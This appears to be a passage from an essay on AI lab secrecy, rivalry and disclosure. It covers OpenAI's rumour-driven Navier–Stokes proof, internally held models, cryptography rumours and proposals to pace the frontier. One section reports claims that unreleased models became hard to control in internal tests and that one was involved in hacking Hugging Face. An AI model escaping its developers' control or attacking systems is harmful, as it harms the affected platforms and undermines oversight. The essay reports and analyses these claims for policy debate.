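In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison reached a similar figure of $6.5 million, based on the roughly 130 billion tokens the agents wrote for Navier–Stokes and the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which would cost $15 million at the same price.

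### What the rumour changed

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems was false; they had solved a related problem. The rumour was still as effective as a true existence signal, because OpenAI concluded from it that AI could solve such problems.

OpenAI attributes the effort to the rumours and to a "step change in performance" in the model it had begun training four days earlier. The rumours explain the timing of the effort, and probably the size of its budget. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Sam Altman as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

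Curiosity does not explain why the attempt succeeded, since mathematicians had known about the $1 million prize for 26 years and so already had a motive to solve the problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked mainly with models that anyone could buy, and Buckmaster says their progress was slow for most of the year. OpenAI had a much stronger model, and partway through it switched its agents to a version with more training.

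OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on famous problems within months anyway, and it would have heard about the Euler proof once Buckmaster and Alpöge had made it readable and published it. The rumour therefore probably brought the Navier–Stokes solution forward by weeks or months rather than years, though only OpenAI's plans from August could confirm this.

Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute whether the company learned more than the rumour. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to "forcing", the use of an outside force, only after hearing about his work. That would have given OpenAI a hint about the method, which is much more useful than an existence signal. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the unpublished work. It says it is unlikely that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's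 use of its products helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

Published research offers a more innocent explanation for the similar route. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing flows that break down, each made of infinitely many well-behaved layers. Their construction needed a rough outside force, whereas the prize problem allows only a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official problem also has versions with an outside force, which OpenAI says it gave to separate groups of agents. As with Google's quantum circuit, the main idea was already public, and someone had to be motivated to complete the work.

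The leak clearly hurried Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had planned to keep working on a more elegant account of their results, but published as soon as they realised that OpenAI was competing with them. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". The haste harmed only readability, because a computer had already checked the proof.

A second episode was even faster. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that certain algebraic formulas are much harder to compute than others. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, but Anthropic proved a somewhat stronger result, so OpenAI did not simply copy the paper. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it in response, or the two companies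 may have finished at almost the same time. In the first case, Anthropic's announcement would have affected when OpenAI published its proof but not when it found it.

### Mythos Preview and what OpenAI did next

In April 2026, Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview, in much more detail than a rumour would provide. Anthropic said that the model could find serious software flaws and gave access only to selected organisations. Rivals learned how much progress Anthropic had made, but not which methods it had used.

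OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that nobody outside the company could stop the release. Government testers could not properly verify that the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had no duty to listen to them. The article adds that Anthropic could have done the same, and that a leak concerning Mythos that week cast doubt on Anthropic's security.

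Most of the work on GPT-5.5 must have come before the Mythos announcement, because a new training run takes perhaps three months. OpenAI could still have responded to Mythos by bringing the release date forward or shortening its tests, but it also had other reasons to hurry. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described intensifying competition in early March, a month before the announcement. Within hours of the Defense Department cutting its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

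OpenAI seemed more cautious later in the year. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. In September OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, so the April announcement may have set an example of caution, though OpenAI gave its own test results as the reason.

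Anthropic did not match OpenAI's slowdown, at least at first. Within days, it said in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, it released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models.

OpenAI's dated internal schedules could show whether the Mythos announcement hurried the release of GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had set the release date and safety tests before April and kept to both, the announcement did not hurry the release. Without such records, the order of events fits Ding's model, in which warnings provoke a rival, but it also fits two companies following their own plans.

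### Models that stay inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both confirmed that they have stronger models than the ones they sell. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it said brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), employees used it heavily for programming and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. The improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. OpenAI described the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

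*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some employees reportedly wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

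These sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how large the gap is. In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the gap exists. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The companies reveal some of this progress themselves when they publish their models' results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. A rival can infer a great deal about a model's ability from such results, even if it learns nothing about how the company trained it.

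### The cryptography rumours of November

Rumours about hidden results also spread beyond the companies. In late November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were withholding at least one major discovery in cryptography, but much less sure what it was. The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) reported on 28 November that several researchers had heard of algorithms for breaking public-key cryptography efficiently. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy wondered whether the companies' silence on the subject meant they had already succeeded, much as Flerov had drawn a conclusion from missing physics papers. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, thought it unlikely that any discovery would break encryption by the end of the week.

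Part of the truth came out two days later, when Michael DeBono discovered the title of Anthropic's forthcoming paper. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, had posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anyone can compute the hash of a guess and see whether it matches, so DeBono used AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched.

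Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new ciphers that should resist quantum computers depend on the difficulty of those problems. The discovery is important, but it does not threaten messages today because the algorithm needs a large quantum computer and would be too slow to be practical even on one. Systems that use these ciphers also tend to combine them with older ones.

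The claim that a company can break encryption now in use remains only a rumour. Aaronson says he cannot entirely dismiss the many such stories, but he has no specific information and cannot trace their origin.

In both September and November the rumour was more dramatic than the discovery behind it. People found out that something had happened, but the silence kept them from learning how limited it was. Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once people began to talk, since the result posed no immediate threat.

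### Would more disclosure make rivals race harder?

Willison concludes that merely knowing about an unpublished solution may now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first. The Navier–Stokes case supports him, because OpenAI says it started work after hearing a rumour. Records of rivals who heard such news and did not change their plans would count against him.

But OpenAI mostly redirected existing computing power to mathematics for about four days. Nothing suggests that the rumour made it buy more chips or begin training its next model sooner, which would matter much more in a race to build more powerful AI. A laboratory's announcement can change which problem a rival works on in a given week without changing its total effort over a year.

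Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he explains why he changed his mind. AGI here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. He now expects rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can" whether or not they hear about a milestone. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of milestones through spying, as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not. Secrecy would then hide the danger mainly from the public and from scientists who could help.

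Kokotajlo guessed that a new ability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and he expected companies to lengthen that gap. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most powerful AI was trustworthy, under pressure from leaders who wanted to use it. He proposed that companies publish their internal models' test scores and their arguments that the models are safe, allow employees to criticise those arguments in public, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models under close monitoring. The companies would still keep the weights secret. He thought this would multiply the brainpower checking for danger by between ten and a thousand.

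Many people inside the companies agree that competition is already fierce. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

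If rivals were already racing as hard as they could, no company would slow down voluntarily, and news could not speed any of them up. OpenAI's pause on parts of Astra is a small exception to the first prediction, and its sudden interest in Millennium problems is an exception to the second. Kokotajlo qualified his claim enough to allow for both. It would be much harder to reconcile with a sustained rise in rivals' spending on new models, beyond what they had already planned, after a milestone was disclosed.

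His comparison with Soviet spying also fits China better than it fits American companies, which probably know less about one another's unreleased models than Stalin knew about the bomb. They could learn from published scores which abilities were within reach, and could use the scores to persuade investors to fund an effort to catch up. Outside access to a strong internal model could help competitors copy it by distillation. Kokotajlo accepts that disclosure would have costs but thinks people tend to exaggerate them. His case depends mainly on the size of the speed-up, which nobody has measured.

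### The danger of hidden progress itself

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the researcher Charlotte Stix worry more about what happens inside AI companies than about how rivals react. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), they call the internal and often private development of AI a serious threat to society. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

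Internal models can also help to build their successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At twice the old speed, a disclosure gap of three to nine months hides as much progress as a gap of six to eighteen months used to. The public's picture of the leading models therefore becomes more outdated as research speeds up, even if secrecy has no effect on rivals.

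A long record of heavy internal use without serious incidents would be evidence against Bengio and Stix's view, provided that outsiders could examine it. Such a record is hard to establish while companies decide what to disclose. METR's estimate shows one way outsiders can learn more, since the group estimated the pace of Anthropic's research without the company putting its models on sale.

### Using a lead to buy time

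Bostrom's case for secrecy depends on the leader using its margin for safety. Anthropic did use some time this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

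Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay is some evidence that a leading company will give up time for caution, which critics of the argument from secrecy often doubt. The delay does not show that secret techniques created the lead, which could also have come from computing power or talented staff. The company also needed part of the six weeks to guard its secrets better.

The delay may also achieve little, because Anthropic's rivals can keep working in the meantime. The six weeks can still be useful if Anthropic uses them to make its next model safer or harder to steal, but they give the rest of the world little extra time to prepare. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

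Amodei also proposed a rule that would apply to every new leading model. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the model for its own AI research. Anthropic has committed itself to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds itself up:

| Wait before internal use | Delay to superintelligence |
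|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

In the simulation, a 60-day wait has a modest effect because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The wait adds about a third of a year, while Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The simulated result would change if the newest model were far more useful for research than the one before.

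Rivals' behaviour during the delay will be a better test. If they use the six weeks to catch up and do no safety work, Anthropic will have a smaller lead and less time for caution next time. If they slow down too, the announcement will have achieved what a secret delay could not, because a rival can match only the restraint it knows about. Fudenberg and Koh's model of slow-down agreements depends on this. There are some signs that rivals are interested in slowing down. Altman has publicly backed his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section on OpenAI's own wish to slow down. But employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

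Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, no company could gain enough time by keeping its techniques secret. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have the United States continue its research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely.
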